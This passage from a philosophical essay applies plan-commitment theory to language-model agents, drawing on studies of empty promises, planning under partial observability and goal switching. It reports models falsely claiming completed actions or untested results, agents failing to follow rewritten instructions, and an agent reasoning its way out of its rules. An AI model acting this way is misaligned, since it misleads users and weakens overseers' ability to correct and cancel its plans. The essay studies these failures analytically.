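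In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 293 requests for reminders and other follow-ups. When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, they promised something they couldn't do, or claimed to have done something they hadn't, in 45.9 per cent of replies. The rate for GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, was only 4.4 per cent, mainly because it explained what it couldn't do.

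GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the replies, including its own. It tended to find failures where human annotators found none, but the small models still failed in at least 31.5 per cent of replies after a correction for this.

The researchers then told the models when they would run and what they could not do. This reduced the small models' failures to 25 per cent when they had no tools, but made no difference to the failure rate when they had a scheduler. With a scheduler but without the added information, the models failed to use the tool for about 8 per cent of the promises that required one. This figure excludes replies that mainly asked the user for details.

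The first result suggests that some empty promises come from false beliefs. If a model assumes it will be running tomorrow, its plan may be coherent, and correcting the assumption should help. If a model promises a reminder but doesn't use an available scheduler, that looks more like means-end incoherence, because it didn't take the necessary means. But the model may never have intended to remind anyone, and may only have produced the kind of sentence that usually follows such a request. In that case it had no plan for the norm to apply to.

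### How far ahead to commit

An agent with incomplete information has to decide how much of its plan to settle before it acts. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared two approaches on 100 problems in which an agent has to reach a coin somewhere in nine rooms without a map. "Aggressive" agents guessed the missing connections, planned the whole route and replanned when a move failed. "Conservative" agents planned only with connections they had already seen.

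The three models in the study, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, solved similar shares of the problems either way. With reliable statistics about which rooms adjoin, the aggressive agents needed about 40 per cent fewer model calls than the conservative ones, but more of their attempts failed. Without the statistics, they saved few calls and failed far more often. The conservative agents never received the statistics, so the study doesn't separate the benefit of the information from the benefit of committing to a longer plan.

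Bratman's theory doesn't favour either kind of agent in general, since how much to leave open depends on how much effort it takes to reconsider and how much harm a mistake would do. But agents that wrote out their assumptions in a formal planning language treated the statistics almost as facts. Suppose each of four connections on a route has an 83 per cent chance of existing. If they are independent, the chance that the whole route exists is 0.83^4, or about 47 per cent. An agent that treats all four as certain can have a plan that is consistent with its beliefs but fails more often than it works.

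Misplaced confidence also seems to explain many of the results in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026). The study tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each on 50 tasks, such as stacking blocks and placing hospital patients in beds, and checked every action against exact rules. When the models had to write a complete plan in advance, the best combination of model and prompt solved 78 per cent of the 40 solvable tasks. The best result was 40 per cent when they acted step by step.

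This is surprising because an agent acting step by step could always write the complete plan first and then carry it out, and the researchers proved that it would then do at least as well, given enough steps. But the agents checked the current situation before only 7.3 per cent of their actions, and most attempts ended when the agent tried something impossible at that point.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compare these agents to the bold agents in the Tileworld, which finish their plans without reconsidering. The comparison is a little misleading, because a bold agent has a plan to finish. The researchers say these agents probably failed because they committed to one action at a time before they had a complete plan. If so, the cause was too little planning rather than too much stability.

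The agents also recognised that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts at impossible tasks. Intending to complete a task they believed was impossible would have violated plan consistency, but more likely they never formed the belief. The researchers chose models without training in long reasoning, so these success rates are a poor guide to current agents.

### A rule for reopening a plan

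None of these studies directly tests whether an agent that has settled a question is less ready to reopen it. Designers still have to decide how readily an agent should reopen a settled question. In 2024, Cariani proposed a general rule for artificial agents in *Philosophical Studies*. The rule would supply the conditions for IRMA's override, which IRMA's designers had left open.

One might have the machine reconsider whenever the new option is much more desirable overall. But working out how desirable an option is overall is most of what deliberation involves, so the machine would save little effort. Cariani suggests looking instead at the separate features that make options desirable, which he calls determinants, and using only those that the agent can assess at almost no cost. The agent should reconsider if, for at least one such feature *d*:

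d(new option) − d(current option) > the threshold for d

Each feature has its own threshold. The current option is the one the agent has already chosen for the same question. The agent considers an option that passes the test, but may still reject it.

In the shop example, suppose every job has a priority from 1 to 5 that the agent can read at a glance. The migration has priority 3, and the agent reconsiders only if a new request exceeds that by more than a threshold of 1. If the colleague's request has priority 4, the agent keeps to its plan and offers to add the column after the copying. If the request has priority 5, the agent reconsiders, and might postpone the copying by a day or find that a phone column in the new table would do just as well. Both results are sensible, and the agent reaches them with little thought.

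The rule works less well when the important facts are hidden. Suppose a request with priority 1 asks the agent to pause the copying while someone checks two customers' addresses. In fact, the addresses are wrong because the software has been failing to save some changes in both databases. The agent could discover this only by investigating, so the request doesn't pass the test. Cariani accepts results of this kind because an agent that investigated every possibility would make little progress. If the agent came to believe that the migration was losing records, plan consistency would require it to revise its plan even though the request failed the test, but it would have to investigate to form that belief.

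If any single feature can reopen a plan, an agent may also reconsider too often. Suppose it tracks ten independent features, and a typical new option has a 10 per cent chance of passing the threshold on each. The chance that the option passes at least one threshold, and so reopens the plan, is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. A designer who adds features therefore has to raise the thresholds too.

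The agent also has to recognise with little effort that an option conflicts with its plan. It isn't obvious that a phone column would break a copying program. The second session might see the conflict only because the notes mention it, and a list of remaining steps would not have been enough to reveal it.

### Which justification carries over

Cariani's rule specifies how an agent can be stable, but not why it should be. One of Bratman's two justifications for the norms on plans applies better to artificial agents than the other.

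The pragmatic justification for the norms requires only that an agent have limited resources and need to coordinate. Language-model agents have limited resources because every call to the model takes time and money. These limits may matter less as models become faster and cheaper, but the agents will still need to coordinate. The developer's colleague can't rely on a table staying the same until Friday if the agent might change it in every session. The agent's second session also has to build on the first.

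When an agent works for someone else, the user's ends are the obvious substitute for a person's own rational desires. With that substitution, the argument shows that the developer should want an agent whose plans are coherent and reasonably stable, and that an agent without such plans is a bad one. It doesn't show that the agent itself has a reason to be coherent, any more than a clock's keeping bad time shows that the clock has a reason to keep good time.

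This also makes harmless inconsistency, like that of the woman with two plans for Saturday, less puzzling. If an agent's notes briefly contained two incompatible steps and the agent removed one before anyone relied on either, the developer would have little reason to complain. For an agent that is only a tool, the pragmatic account may not need to explain more.

The justification from self-governance requires the agent to have a standpoint of its own. Menon and colleagues' results cast doubt on whether several of the models they tested had one. Given the same instructions, the same model pursued different goals depending on whose work it was continuing. GPT-5.1 held to its goal, but this might show only that it follows instructions reliably. In that case it is more like Millgram's battalion commander, and the pragmatic account is enough to explain why its plans should be coherent.

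One could reply that training gives a model lasting tendencies, and that these are its own policies, just as people's policies are their own even though many come from their upbringing. But these tendencies would form a standpoint only if they guided the agent's choices across different tasks and fit together with its plans, and none of these studies looked for that. Even if some agents have a standpoint, Bratman argued only that a planning agent who can already govern itself over time is under rational pressure to care about doing so. His argument gives designers no reason to build this capacity into a machine that lacks it.

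### An agent that can question its rules

In his 1992 conjecture about designers, Bratman assumed that the machine would not ask whether to follow its strategy in a particular case, but a language-model agent might well ask. If the developer puts Cariani's rule in the agent's instructions, the agent can work out that the rule exists to save time and protect other people's plans, and argue that breaking it today would serve both purposes better. If the agent accepts the rule only for its results, it faces Smart's problem after all.

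The designer can avoid this for some rules by enforcing them outside the model. For example, a separate program could block any change to the old customer table until the copying is complete. The block would hold even if the model generated an argument for an exception. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend a reliable outside check of this kind to catch impossible actions before an agent attempts them. Rules that take judgment to apply are harder to enforce this way.

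Bratman holds that reflective people must reconsider in obvious cases unless they have a special reason to distrust their judgment. A language-model agent may have such a reason if it tends to treat likely guesses as facts or to report tests that it didn't run. But unlike the woman at the theatre door, it can ask the person it is working for.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 cases look to an agent like obvious exceptions and 80 of them are. A justified exception gains 5 points, and a mistaken one loses 40 because it damages data. If the agent trusts its own judgment, it scores (80 × 5) − (20 × 40) = −400. If it asks the developer every time, loses 1 point per question, and always gets a correct answer, it scores (80 × 5) − 100 = +300. If mistakes were rare enough or did little enough damage, the agent would do better to decide for itself.

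### Whose plan should be stable

Asking helps only if the agent acts on the answer. The developer plans to move her records, and the agent has a plan for doing this on her behalf. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, describes such an agent as acting under a mandate, an authorisation that the person it serves can revoke. The agent's plan should therefore be stable against its own second thoughts, a colleague's request or the bad example of an earlier session, but the agent should change the plan if the developer changes her mind.

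Cariani's rule doesn't provide for this difference, even if we treat the developer's wishes as one more feature and set its threshold at zero. Any new instruction from her would then make the agent reconsider, but it might conclude that the migration was still a good idea and carry on after she had cancelled it. One of Cohen and Levesque's weaker commitments would work better, with the agent committed to the migration only as long as the developer wants it. If she cancelled it, the agent would have no decision to make about whether to continue.

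An agent can resist pressure to abandon a goal and still fail to change goals when its instructions change. In a further test, Menon and colleagues let agents pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote their standing instructions to make reducing emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had both resisted outside pressure, consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The version of Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before it answers was much better at switching, and the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. So resisting pressure doesn't have to make an agent unresponsive to new instructions. The researchers didn't announce the change, and an agent might respond better to a user who plainly said she had changed her mind.

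Yang's *Proactive AI* (2026) goes further and has the system reconsider every pending message before sending it. For example, a user mentions an interview the next day, and the assistant plans to wish her luck in the morning. If she then reports that the interview is off, the assistant should drop the message. Users can also cancel pending messages. Constant reconsideration suits messages like this one because it takes little effort and nobody else is relying on them. If the agent in the shop example reconsidered every step, its plan would be little more than a record of what it currently favors, and the colleague couldn't rely on the table staying as it was. The developer needs to be able to cancel the plan, but she doesn't need the agent to keep reconsidering it.

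The agent may still have planning to do after a cancellation. Suppose the developer cancels the migration after step 4, when the shop is already reading from the new database. The agent has to switch the shop back to the old database before it can safely delete the new one. Cariani treats how to revise a plan as a separate question from when to reconsider it. Here, the agent drops its intention to migrate but now has to intend to restore the old arrangement safely, and this new intention also has to be coherent.

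It may also be unclear whose change of mind counts. Menon and colleagues gave agents one goal in their standing instructions and the opposite goal in a user's message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the standing instructions in every run, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user. Which response is right depends on who wrote the instructions and who sent the message. Ferreira distinguishes between the person an agent serves, the person who gives it a task, and the owner who can shut it down. These may be three different people. In the shop example, the notes should state that only the developer can cancel the migration. The second session could then drop the plan if she asked, and treat her colleague's request as one more option to check against the plan.
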